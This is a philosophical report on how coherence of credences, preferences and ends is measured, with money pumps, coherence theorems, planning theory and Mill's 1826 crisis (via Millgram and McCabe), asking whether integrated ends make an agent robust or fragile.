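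De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, address why anyone should try to become less incoherent if nobody can be perfectly coherent. They propose identifying a benefit of full coherence, then finding a way of approaching coherence that provides more and more of that benefit. Protection from guaranteed losses is a suitable benefit. If no single bet can have a stake above 1, the largest guaranteed loss equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. The woman with the rain tickets could become coherent by lowering each credence by 0.1, a total change of 0.2, which equals her guaranteed loss.

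De Bona and Staffel had already made a similar case for accuracy in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), which showed that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make credences more accurate. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squares of the errors. If someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, the total is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Changing both credences to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.50 in either case, so her accuracy is sure to improve.

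In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek objects that exposure to guaranteed losses is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. He discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. Joshua can choose a bet that pays 3 for heads and 4 for tails, or one that loses 1 for heads and pays 6 for tails. If he relies on his credence in heads, he chooses the second, which is worth 4.6 on average, compared with 3.8 for the first. If he moves to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails, he is safe from Dutch books but switches to the worse bet.

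The better repair is to raise his credence in tails to 0.8, the value his evidence supports. Staffel doesn't claim that people should always move to the nearest coherent credences, and Konek thinks her general strategy still works if we measure practical value by how well credences guide choices. But Konek's example shows that an agent can become more coherent by moving away from the evidence.

Babic raises a different worry, that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck, because the evidence they happen to receive can change which of them is more coherent. De Bona and Staffel propose that an incoherent agent should plan her responses to new evidence so that they don't add to her possible guaranteed loss. This gives her a limited kind of robustness, because her existing incoherence doesn't make her plans for learning any worse.

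### Money pumps

Preferences can expose an agent to similar losses. Suppose a colleague of the doctor's has three job offers and three ends: living near his family, treating difficult cases and earning a good salary. His ends rank the jobs as follows:

| End | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living near his family | Clinic | Hospital | University |
| Treating difficult cases | Hospital | University | Clinic |
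| Earning a good salary | University | Clinic | Hospital |

He compares the jobs two at a time and prefers whichever serves more of his ends. He therefore prefers the clinic to the hospital, the hospital to the university, and the university to the clinic. Each end gives a sensible ranking, but combining the rankings this way makes his preferences circular.

Gustafsson (2022) explains how to exploit such an agent with a money pump. Suppose the colleague starts with the clinic job. He will swap it for the university job, and then swap that for the hospital job. Since he prefers the clinic to the hospital, he will pay a small fee to swap back. He now has the job he started with and less money, and someone could repeat the process.

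An agent with circular preferences who saw all the offers in a money pump coming might refuse the first one. Philosophers had already designed a money pump for agents who plan backwards from the last offer, but it assumed that an agent would still trust himself to choose rationally at a point he could have reached only by choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) gives a version that does not need this assumption. Foresight alone is therefore not a complete defence of circular preferences.

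Even so, the losses may be small in practice. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated how much money someone could extract from shoppers whose food purchases were inconsistent. They found many inconsistencies, but the amounts were mostly small, and the data didn't justify rejecting the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, also defend the amount that can be extracted as a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from maximising utility.

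### Afriat's efficiency index

Economists usually have to infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper, they infer that she prefers the one she bought. Consider a shopper who buys two goods on two occasions:

| Prices | Bundle she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |

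She seems to prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4) on the first occasion and the reverse on the second. A utility function gives each bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles the agent likes more. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good fits both purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat's index measures how serious the conflict is. We shrink the budget on each occasion to a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent, and infer that she prefers her choice only to bundles that cost less than the smaller budget. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. If *e* is 0.9, the budget is 9 and the other bundle still costs less, so the contradiction remains. If *e* is 0.8, the budget is 8, exactly the cost of the other bundle, so we no longer infer a strict preference and her index is 0.8. A fully consistent shopper scores 1.

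Many economists would say that she wastes 20 per cent of her income. That seems right in this case, because buying each bundle at the other occasion's prices would have cost her 16 instead of 20. But Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example where the index and the possible saving differ. A shopper spends 1 on each of two occasions, when the other bundle would have cost 0.5 on one occasion and 0.8 on the other. The index is again 0.8, but buying each bundle on the other occasion would save 35 per cent. The index reflects only the smaller of the two savings, because removing either preference is enough to remove the inconsistency, whereas swapping the purchases combines both savings.

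Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more carefully. If a shopper's index is 0.8, then under some utility function she could never have saved much more than 20 per cent while reaching the same utility. But under any well-behaved utility function, she could have saved almost 20 per cent on at least one occasion. Echenique recommends this kind of wording but still objects to using the index to rank people's rationality. In another of his examples, Alice follows one set of tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between two sets every period. Both score 0.8, although Alice's preferences are far more stable.

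### Does avoiding exploitation require a single utility function?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that agents who don't behave as if they were maximising expected utility needlessly lose something they want. Expected utility is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Yudkowsky is partly interested in what advanced artificial intelligence would be like, and if the argument works, an AI that stopped wasting resources would come to look as if it were maximising a single utility function. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives an example from Steve Omohundro: someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxis.

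Elliott Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite don't prove this. The best-known one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented by expected utility, but not that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything.

Thornley's main target is completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The doctor might violate it. If she were indifferent between the clinic and the hospital, a small improvement to the clinic's offer, such as free use of a house, would make her prefer the clinic. If she would still be unable to decide, she has a gap in her preferences, like Rawls's traveller choosing between Rome and Paris.

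This gap could lead the doctor into an avoidable loss. She could give up the clinic job that comes with the house for the hospital job, and then give that up for the clinic job without the house. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up worse off than when she started. Under Thornley's rule, she never chooses an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She can still move to the hospital, but she can't then accept the clinic job without the house, so she avoids the loss without having to rank the two jobs.

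Gustafsson disagrees. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he thinks there are compelling money pumps for three axioms, including completeness, and he argues against "resolute choice", in which agents stick to earlier plans even when they would now choose differently. Thornley's rule does make the doctor's options depend on her past. Someone with the same hospital job and tastes who had never turned down the house could accept the clinic's basic offer. Still, the rule never makes her choose something she likes less, because she has no preference between the hospital and the basic clinic job. That makes it easier to defend than a plan that requires her to act against her present preferences.

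Part of the disagreement is about what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital also uses the term for results showing that choices or beliefs with certain properties fit a mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a coherence theorem in that sense, even if it proves nothing about exploitation.

Losses are also hard to identify from behaviour alone. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, any history of behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that ranks that exact history above all others. Omohundro's traveller may enjoy taxi rides, so we can only call the fares a waste if we already know something about what the traveller wants.

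An agent with several ends can also avoid money pumps without a single utility function, by rejecting any change that harms one of those ends. Suppose the doctor accepts a change only if it helps at least one of her two ends and harms neither. No series of changes can then leave her worse off by either end.

But vetoes can lead to avoidable loss in another way. Suppose one offer would set back her end of living near her parents by 1 and advance her medical career by 3, while a second would do the reverse. She refuses both, although together they would have advanced each end by 2. If she knows that both are coming, she can accept them as a package. If the two kinds of offer arrive unpredictably but equally often, accepting them all would serve both ends better on average. An agent who faces many such decisions therefore has some reason to settle on a rate of exchange between her ends, which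 takes her closer to having a single utility function.

Even then, she needn't have a dominant end. A utility function can record how much of one end she would give up for another while she still wants both for their own sake.

### The same score with different consequences

Two systems can have the same coherence score and respond very differently to a failure. In the doctor's case, Shogenji's ratio for the clinic closing and her parents leaving was 2.5. If she learns that the clinic won't close, the chance of her parents leaving falls from 20 to 12.5 per cent. Suppose instead that each event has a probability of 40 per cent and that neither can happen without the other. The ratio is still 2.5, but learning that the clinic won't close reduces the chance of her parents leaving to zero.

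Overlap can be even more misleading. It is one third both in the doctor's original case and when each event has a probability of 60 per cent and both together have a probability of 30 per cent. In the second case, learning that the clinic won't close raises the chance of her parents leaving from 60 to 75 per cent.

The full set of probabilities shows how one belief should change when another proves false, but it doesn't show what depends on what. The doctor links the two events only because both depend on the factory. If a charity promised to keep the clinic open whatever happened, the chance of her parents leaving would still be 20 per cent, because their staying in the village never depended on the clinic.

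Measures based on choices have a similar limitation. Suppose two people regularly buy running shoes and vegetables, and both score 1 on Afriat's index. One buys them only for his health, while the other loves running and likes vegetables. If both stopped caring about their health, the first would have no reason to buy either, while the second would keep buying both. Their earlier purchases might not have shown this difference.

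## The case that integrated ends support one another

A coherence score can't be used to tell how losing one end would affect an agent's other ends, so any case for integration has to rest on the links between ends. Philosophers have given several reasons to think these links help, some of which directly concern robustness. Others concern what justifies an agent's ends or what it takes to act at all, and these need a further argument to connect them to which ends survive when one fails.

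### Support from many sides

Some moral theories are shaped like a pyramid, with one or two general principles at the top justifying everything below. Richardson rejects this structure in *Practical coherence*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*. He argues that if any norms have warrant of their own, they are probably specific ones, scattered among a person's commitments. Garver's review of the book, also titled *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, quotes Richardson's criticism of Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who wanted to derive everything from a few self-evident axioms. Sidgwick assumed that general judgments are the most authoritative, but many of our firmest judgments are concrete. The doctor may be surer that she should be with her mother after next month's operation than of any principle about what children owe their parents.

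Richardson thinks people gather this scattered warrant by connecting their norms. "I should look after my parents" doesn't entail "I should take the clinic job", but the doctor's other norms can support the step from one to the other. For example, she may believe that looking after people means being there rather than sending money, and that a village with no other doctor needs her more than a large hospital does.

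This claim about justification explains why her commitments are reasonable, but not why she would keep most of them after losing one. The philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) provides the missing step in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, though he is writing about scientific theories. He starts from the physicist Richard Feynman's contrast between "Greek" theorists, who derive everything from a few axioms, and "Babylonian" ones, who know many results and many routes between them. Feynman compared a Babylonian theory to a bridge with more members than it needs. A Babylonian who forgets one result can rebuild it from the others.

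Suppose each support has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures are independent. A conclusion that needs all three supports has a 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, chance of holding, which is lower than the 90 per cent chance for each support alone. If any one of the three is enough, the conclusion fails only when all three fail, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

Independent support also limits how far damage spreads. Wimsatt explains that a contradiction in a theory undermines the results that depend on it, then the results that depend on those. The damage stops at any result with independent support. He thinks this may be why scientific theories can contain contradictions without collapsing entirely.

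The same can happen with ends. Suppose the doctor takes the clinic job and stays for ten years. She came for her parents' sake, but now she also trains young doctors at the clinic, and her husband has a workshop in the village. If her parents move away, her end of living in the village survives the loss of its original reason, because she still has other good reasons to stay.

It survived because each remaining reason was enough on its own. Richardson's idea of gathering warrant also covers a different case, in which many weak reasons add up to one sufficient reason. Wimsatt quotes the philosopher Charles Peirce, who compared good reasoning to a cable made of many slender fibres. But a cable survives a broken fibre only if the others can carry the load. If the doctor's four weak reasons for staying only just outweigh a better salary elsewhere, she needs all of them, and losing any one would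 make her lose the end.

### Finding a new version of an end

When a means fails, the agent can look for another means to the same end, or she can reconsider what the end amounts to. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls the second process specification. It relates an end, such as "treat patients", to a more definite version of itself, such as "practise medicine in a village". He distinguishes specification from both applying a rule and finding a means.

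An end usually has many possible versions, so an agent needs a way to choose among them. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom to propose that the agent should choose the version that makes all her ends fit together best.

Suppose the clinic closes. On the constraint measure, the doctor could either keep the end of living near her parents without any means of achieving it, or drop it. Specification gives her another option. She had been pursuing one version of the end, which was to live in the village and have supper with her parents most evenings. She still wants to treat patients, and she also wants to help her father, who is losing his sight, learn to get around on his own. She considers three new versions:

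- She could stay in the village without a job. She would still have supper with her parents, but she would have to give up medicine.
- She could work at the hospital and phone them every evening. That would let her treat patients, but her father needs someone to walk the route to the shop with him.
- She could work long shifts at the hospital, spending four days a week in the city and three in the village. She would see her parents less than she had hoped, but she could still treat patients and help her father.

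She chooses the third version, rejecting the first because she wants to treat patients and the second because she wants to help her father. If she cared only about living near her parents, she would have no reason to prefer the third version to the first. Her other ends therefore help her repair the damage after a means fails. This mechanism does concern robustness, in the sense that a failure spreads but is easy to repair.

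However, each extra end also rules out options. If the doctor had a child at school in the city, she might not be able to spend three days a week in the village, and perhaps no version would fit everything she wanted. Other ends are most useful as guides when there are many options, because when there are few, they may rule out all of them.

The ends that guide the choice are also open to revision. Richardson (1994), in *Reflective sovereignty*, wants to keep a strong system of commitments while allowing an agent to revise any of them. He contrasts his view with that of the philosopher John Dewey, who he thinks stressed revisability so much that he saw little point in building a system. On Richardson's view, the doctor might find that she cares more about her father's independence than about living nearby, and revise both ends together. No single end has to support all the others, so losing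 one need not undermine the rest.

Garver points out that some people would find this unwelcome because an end that reasoning supports today may lose that support tomorrow. An end accepted without reasons is hard to argue away. But if it becomes unattainable, an agent who has never asked what she valued about it has little to go on in choosing a replacement.

### Noticing mistakes

Links can also protect an agent from false beliefs by helping her find them. Sidgwick held that a conflict between principles is "absolute proof that at least one of the formulae need qualification". *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (Sayre-McCord 1985) quotes this while describing how many philosophers build a moral theory. They look for principles that would justify their convictions, and when a principle clashes with a conviction, they reexamine both. They may decide that the principle was wrong or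 that they were never very sure of the conviction, or they may find a new principle that removes the clash.

The doctor could discover a practical mistake in the same way. She believes the clinic will stay open, but her mother mentions that the village pharmacy is closing because the health authority has withdrawn its funding. The clinic depends on the same authority. If the doctor makes that connection, rather than treating the closure only as family news, she can ask whether her job is at risk before she signs a lease.

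A conflict between two beliefs doesn't show which one to give up, but more links help with this too. Wimsatt draws on the philosopher Clark Glymour, who argued that scientists should test as many hypotheses as possible in as many different ways as possible, because otherwise they may blame the wrong one for a bad result. Wimsatt says that when the parts of a theory have many connections, it is relatively easy to find a fault and work out what a replacement would have to do. He compares this to designing a car so that mechanics can easily diagnose and repair it. In the doctor's case, a third piece of evidence, such as the authority cancelling its advertisement for a clinic nurse, would suggest that her belief about the clinic is the mistaken one.

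This is a claim about robustness, because finding a false belief early limits the damage. The argument works less well for ends. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but two conflicting ends may both be worth having. The doctor makes no mistake in wanting both to live near her parents and to treat patients. The conflict shows that she can't carry out all her plans, and she can choose which to change.

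An agent can also remove a conflict by giving up the wrong thing. The doctor, for example, might persuade herself that her mother had misheard. Sayre-McCord thinks coherence should be at most an ideal, and argues that insisting on it in the moral theories we actually use would ensure that they are wrong. The detection argument depends only on the weaker claim that a conflict is worth investigating, which an agent can do without resolving it immediately.

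### Keeping a plan through small changes

An agent who always adopted the most coherent set of ends might never settle on any. The 2001 dissertation *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* warns that pursuing coherence is dangerous without some stability over time, because even minor changes in circumstances can radically change which set of commitments is the most coherent.

*Planning and the Stability of Intention*, by the philosopher Michael Bratman, explains where this stability can come from. Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions about the future instead of making each decision when it arises. First, we aren't "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time, and we often have too little of it when we need to act. Second, intentions help people coordinate. Bratman's wife can meet him at the airport on Sunday only if he has already settled on flying home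 that day.

Most plans are partial, and the agent fills them in later. Bratman describes two requirements for doing so. Her plans must be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, and she must add means in time to carry them out, which he calls means-end coherence. Together they save a good deal of thought. In his example, Bratman plans to fly on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. He is meeting a friend that afternoon, so he can rule out the afternoon limousine without weighing its merits and only has to choose between a taxi and a bus.

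*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turns this into a design for artificial agents. When such an agent discovers that a means won't work, it looks for another to fill the gap in its larger plan. Similarly, if the railway line to the village closed, the doctor would look for a bus without reconsidering whether to divide her week between two places.

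The doctor also has to ignore some changes that would have affected her original decision. Suppose she hears of another hospital slightly closer to the village. She would choose it if she were starting from scratch, but she has already signed a lease, arranged her shifts and found a neighbour to look in on her father while she is away. Bratman would say it is reasonable for her not to think about switching at all if the benefit would not be worth the trouble of reconsidering.

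People rarely work out explicitly whether to reconsider a plan, since that takes time too. They rely on habits and policies, which Bratman judges by how well they serve the agent's rational desires in the long run. Artificial agents need something similar. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, one mechanism screens out options that conflict with existing plans, while another lets through those important enough to justify reopening a plan. If the second mechanism is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly and gets little benefit from planning, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent sticks to its plan after something important has changed. In *GROVE*, Leask develops a later model of such agents, which revise their intentions to keep them consistent with their beliefs and with one another, while also considering which intentions would be best.

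Of these mechanisms, Bratman's bears most directly on robustness, because it stops small failures from growing into large ones. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) addresses the separate question of why a rational agent ought to follow these norms. The theory's critics include Millgram, but even someone who doubts that rationality requires the norms can accept that limited agents do better with stable plans.

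Yet the same account explains how integration can make an agent fragile. As the doctor adapts her other plans to one intention, that intention becomes harder to give up. Bratman acknowledges that reconsidering such an intention can be complicated and can disrupt coordination with other plans, so she has reason to leave it alone when a change is minor. But if the hospital abolishes long shifts, she can no longer divide her week as planned and must reconsider, however disruptive that is. Stable plans protect her against many small failures, but they can make a large one like this worse, because the lease, the shifts and the arrangement with the neighbour all need attention at once.

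### Unity as a condition of acting

Christine Korsgaard gives a more fundamental reason for unity in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She is replying to Derek Parfit, who argued that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. She accepts his claim for the sake of argument, but says people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as unified.

Korsgaard asks us to imagine that the two halves of someone's brain disagree about what to do, and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. The two halves of the body then try to do different things, and neither half of the brain achieves anything. Because we each have only one body to act with, we have to settle our inner conflicts somehow. We also think of ourselves as choosing among our desires, rather than waiting to see which is strongest, and this requires a principle or way of choosing that we regard as our own.

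Korsgaard extends the argument over time. Careers, friendships and families take years, so anyone who pursues them has to identify with her future self. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She compares a person to a state, which people can form by adopting a way to resolve disputes and make plans together.

This is a claim about agency, and it requires much less than integration. A state needs a way to make decisions, but its regions needn't depend on one another's trade. Similarly, the man who sings in a choir, grows tomatoes and writes to a friend has unity in Korsgaard's sense if he can decide what to do on a free evening, even if his three ends are entirely separate. *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution*, which discusses her later book, finds her notion of unity problematic. Even if she is right about unity, her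 argument doesn't show that an agent with tightly linked ends would be more robust.

The ability to settle conflicts among one's ends indirectly helps with repair. After the clinic closes, the doctor needs some way to choose a new version of her end. Someone without that ability would have trouble recovering from any loss that forced her to choose.

Korsgaard also discusses patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain. In certain experiments the halves work separately, but in everyday life these patients appear normal. One reason is that the halves share a body. If the left half turns the neck to look at something, the right half feels the tug and looks too. The case concerns brain functions rather than ends, but it shows how a connection that nobody designed as a backup can help keep a system coordinated after it loses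 an important link.

### Is mutual support circular?

If ends and beliefs support one another, the support may seem circular. Someone who works only to pay for a car, and wants the car only to drive to work, has no good reason for either.

Berker, in *Coherentism via Graphs*, agrees that a simple circle of beliefs can't justify anything. Suppose one belief supports a second, the second supports a third, and the third supports the first. If support also runs in reverse between denials, so that denying the second belief supports denying the first, then the three denials also support one another. The circle therefore gives as much reason to reject the beliefs as to accept them. Thagard and Verbeurgt's measure had a similar problem without priorities.

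Berker's reply is that coherent beliefs usually support one another jointly. Consider three beliefs the doctor might hold:

1. The village factory is about to close.
2. When a factory like this closes, families leave.
3. Families are about to leave the village.

Any two of these beliefs together support the remaining one, but no single belief supports another by itself. The argument from denials no longer works. If the doctor learns that families aren't leaving, she can conclude that one of the other two beliefs is probably false, but she has no reason to reject both. Berker adds that experiences can be part of the support. Seeing removal vans outside several houses supports the third belief, provided the doctor also believes that the vans aren't just making deliveries.

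This is a good reply to an objection about justification, but the structure it relies on is less robust. Each of the three beliefs needs both of the others, so losing one removes the support that the other two had from the group. Berker answers the charge of circularity with what this report calls joint requirements, but an agent who wants to withstand a loss needs alternative supports.

Berker sketches a definition of coherence that makes the conflict plain. Roughly, it requires any belief in the set to help support any other, together with at least one further member whose help is needed. The doctor's three beliefs meet this requirement. Three beliefs that could each support the others alone would not, although they would survive the loss of a member much better. Berker offers the definition only as an illustration and says it has fatal problems, but it shows that a structure can count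 as coherent because its members need one another's support.

An agent can have both kinds of support. The doctor might have separate evidence for each of her three beliefs, such as a letter from the factory's owners, a study of similar villages and a conversation with families who are packing. If the letter turned out to be a forgery, she would still have good evidence that families were leaving.

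For ends, the circularity objection has a simpler answer. The worker's reasons for the job and the car are circular because he wants neither for its own sake. If he also enjoyed the work, he would have a reason for the job that didn't depend on the car, and through the job a reason for the car as well. Richardson's metaphor fits this case, since connecting ends can gather warrant only if some of them already have it. Linked ends can therefore support one another without circularity, but not through the links alone.

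### When many supports share one basis

An agent may have several supports for an end and still lose them all at once. The doctor might stay in the village for her work at the clinic, her parents and her husband's workshop. If the clinic's patients, her parents' income and her husband's customers all depend on the factory, she has less protection than she thinks, because its closure could undermine all three reasons.

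Wimsatt calls this "illusory robustness" and gives an example from biology. For years, most leading theorists doubted that natural selection among groups was an important force in evolution, and the results of nearly all the mathematical models seemed to support them. When the biologist Michael Wade examined twelve of these models, he found five widely shared assumptions, all unrealistic and each counting strongly against group selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. The results agreed largely because the models shared these assumptions. In Wade's own experiments with flour beetles, selection among groups was often strong enough to overwhelm opposing selection among individuals.

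One reply is that the objection counts only against relying on the number of supports. The doctor can also ask what would make each one fail. If her husband sells most of his furniture in the city, his workshop would survive the factory's closure, so it is a stronger support for her than two other reasons that both depend on the factory. But it can be hard to find out which supports depend on the same thing. Wimsatt warns that even the best investigators can miss a shared basis for a long time, and the doctor is unlikely to examine her reasons for living somewhere as closely as a biologist examines a model.

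Another reply is that loosely connected agents face the same danger. The choir singer's three ends don't depend on one another, but he needs his sight to read music, tend his tomatoes and write his letters, so losing it would harm all three. Keeping ends separate stops one from bringing down another, but doesn't protect them from a common cause. An integrated agent might be more likely to notice the danger, because working out how her ends support one another involves asking what each depends on. But she has more to lose if she misses it, since any end that relied on the failed ones would be at risk too.

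## The case that a single organising project makes an agent fragile

In the autumn of 1826 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then twenty, stopped caring about one end and found out how much of his life had rested on it. Elijah Millgram uses this episode to argue against unified lives. Critics of the argument dispute both the biography and what can be learned from it.

### Mill's crisis

Mill says in his *Autobiography* that from the winter of 1821, when he first read the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, he had "an object in life; to be a reformer of the world". He identified his own happiness with this object. He wanted friends who were fellow workers in the cause, and although he enjoyed other things along the way, he didn't rely on them for his happiness. He thought this arrangement was safe because reform was a distant and lasting goal, which he could always make progress towards but never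 complete.

He had not considered that he might stop wanting it. That autumn, in a low mood that dulled ordinary pleasures, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for in institutions and opinions could happen at that moment. He realised that he would not. "The whole foundation on which my life was constructed fell down," he writes. He no longer cared about the end, so he couldn't see how he would ever care about the means again.

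Mill's circumstances had not changed. Reform was as achievable as before, and he still had his skills and his beliefs about how to achieve it. He kept up his usual work from habit and gave several speeches at his debating society, though he could barely remember that year, unlike the other three he spent speaking there. He compared himself to someone with "a well-equipped ship and a rudder, but no sail".

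Mill's own diagnosis fits this pattern. His father, James Mill, had taught him that people come to love or hate things by associating them with pleasure or pain, and that education should attach pleasure to whatever benefits everyone. His teachers had tried to do this with praise and blame, reward and punishment. But they had also trained him to analyse everything, and he came to think that analysis strengthens our grasp of real connections, including which means lead to which ends, but weakens feelings that only training has attached to things. If he was right, his education preserved the links in his system of ends but destroyed the priority of the end they all led to.

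The worst of it lasted less than six months. Mill then read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel about a boy who resolves to take his dead father's place in the family. It moved him to tears and convinced him that he could still feel. He began to enjoy sunshine, books and conversation again, and found some excitement in working for the public good. He had several relapses, some of them months long, and credited much of his eventual recovery to Wordsworth's poems, which he read in 1828.

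Mill kept the project but no longer made everything depend on it. He now thought that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness, and he made cultivating feeling one of his main concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* says that he never renounced the utilitarian tradition, although the crisis changed how he interpreted it. The failure spread very widely, but he eventually repaired most of the damage.

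Mill had loved music since childhood, and not for the sake of reform. If the damage had spread only to things that depended on reform, he should still have enjoyed music, but he says it did nothing for him during the crisis. His other pleasures had also faded before he asked himself whether achieving his reforms would make him happy. A common cause, such as an episode of depression, seems to explain this better than a failure that spread from reform to his other ends.

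Historians still dispute the causes and nature of Mill's crisis, which Kinzer (2007), in *J.S. Mill Revisited*, lists among the controversial problems in Mill studies. The main source, Mill's *Autobiography*, is "a notoriously guarded document", according to *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, which points out that Mill cut emotional passages about his father from a draft of 1853–54. He wrote even that draft more than 25 years after the crisis.

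### Millgram's argument

Millgram (2019), in *John Stuart Mill and the meaning of life*, examines the popular view that the meaning of a life should be a project, using a version from the philosopher David Wiggins. As Millgram reads Wiggins, a life is meaningful when explaining why any one thing in it matters involves everything else in it that matters. One very large project seems the best way to meet this condition, because everything the person does can contribute to it.

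Mill is the test case because he came as close as anyone to living this way. His father raised him for the utilitarian movement, and he took up its cause as a teenager. According to the editor's introduction to *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, he described Bentham's principle of utility as "the keystone" that gave unity to his ideas. He was also extremely effective. Millgram reasons that if a project couldn't unify even Mill's life, we should doubt that it could unify anyone's.

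In Conversations with Tyler's *Elijah Millgram on the Philosophical Life (Ep. 125)* (2021), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Millgram says that a project serving as the meaning of a life tends to push out everything else. The person also concentrates on making the project's parts fit together, and as they become "more and more tightly wound", cracks appear. In the end the person has neither a unified project nor a unified life.

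McCabe's (2020) review of Millgram's *John Stuart Mill and the Meaning of Life*, which shares the book's title, describes the problems Millgram finds in Mill's case. After the crisis, Mill had lost faith in the project but couldn't escape it, so he needed another motive to continue. According to Millgram, he found it by deferring to people he treated as authorities, first his father and Bentham, and later his wife, Harriet Taylor, and her daughter Helen. He exaggerated their abilities to convince himself that he was right to follow them.

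Millgram also argues that Mill's life contradicted his doctrines. Mill held that pleasure was what mattered but avoided it, and he defended self-direction in *On Liberty* while taking direction from others. Millgram thinks the project even caused Mill's crisis, which began when Mill finally read Bentham's own writings and saw how poor they were. Mill had read Étienne Dumont's French edition in 1821, and a less devoted utilitarian might never have gone on to read the originals.

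Millgram concludes that people should avoid an "overunified life", and that we should revise our idea of a meaningful life so that it applies to loosely organised agents. In the interview he says that a life with several projects may well be fine, that different arrangements suit different people, and that he doesn't regard Mill's life as a failure. His essay in The Philosophers' Magazine places Nietzsche at the opposite extreme from Mill, with a personality too fragmented for any project to bind together. Most people are somewhere in between.

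Cowen objected that nobody's views are fully coherent, and that Mill accomplished a great deal and enjoyed his work. He saw little reason to worry if Mill was deceiving himself about how well it all fitted together. Millgram answered that someone who only thinks he is pursuing a single project has already moved towards the looser middle. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because Mill's troubles then count as the result of too much unity and his successes as the result of having less unity than he thought.

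### What McCabe disputes

McCabe's most useful objection is that Millgram conflates several claims. A life can contain projects without itself being a project, and a person's values can be coherent without a single value dominating them. A life that feels meaningful to the person living it may differ from one that looks meaningful to an observer. That people ought to have projects at all is a further claim. McCabe finds it hard to tell which of these claims Mill's life is supposed to refute.

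Before 1826 Mill's ends fitted together well, depended heavily on one another and all served reform. Because all three were true at once, his crisis also can't show which of them made him fragile.

McCabe also rejects much of the biography. Millgram's evidence that Mill denied himself the pleasures of eating includes the "inedible" breakfast he had every day for most of his life. This was a boiled egg, bread and butter, and tea, which his office served and which many people would enjoy. She thinks it perverse to read Mill's work with Harriet and Helen Taylor as obedience, and a stretch to compare utilitarianism to "a totalitarian micro-state". Mill's letters and diaries suggest he was grateful for his life and contented with it, despite personal tragedies and political disappointments. He walked, played the piano, studied botany, and kept a cat and canaries. She says most people who have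 assessed his life find it meaningful precisely because he struggled against his upbringing and came to direct himself.

These points weaken Millgram's account of Mill's life as a whole more than they weaken the case for fragility. They mostly concern the decades after the crisis, whereas Mill himself said that so much had once depended on reform. The walks and the canaries may even support the case for fragility, if Mill recovered partly because he came to enjoy more things for their own sake.

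McCabe's third objection is that others chose Mill's project for him, as parents do for some child film stars and musical prodigies. A more plausible view would require people to choose their projects as adults, or at least to reaffirm them, and Mill's troubles don't count against that view. Mill's own diagnosis supports her objection, since he blamed the artificial way his teachers had formed his attachments.

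But choosing an end freely affects how likely it is to fail, which is separate from how much else would fail with it. Suppose the doctor had freely chosen medicine, then made friends only with doctors, moved only for jobs and read only medical journals. She might be less likely than Mill to lose interest in her project, but if she did, she could lose just as much.

Millgram concludes that a fully unified project life isn't really possible. McCabe replies that it must be, because Mill lived one. Millgram could answer that Mill's life wasn't fully unified, but then it wouldn't clearly show what happens to people whose lives are. McCabe also thinks Millgram is too strict in requiring a project to occupy someone's entire life.

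Finally, McCabe doubts that the case generalises. Single-mindedly pursuing everyone's happiness may make people unhappy for some special psychological reason, which would be a problem with utilitarianism rather than with projects. Millgram had already met a similar complaint about a different argument, in which he used Mill to show that instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning is only about means to ends, is inconsistent. *On Millgram on Mill* (2004) replies that Mill was not an instrumentalist, so Millgram "has chosen the wrong figure to illustrate the point".

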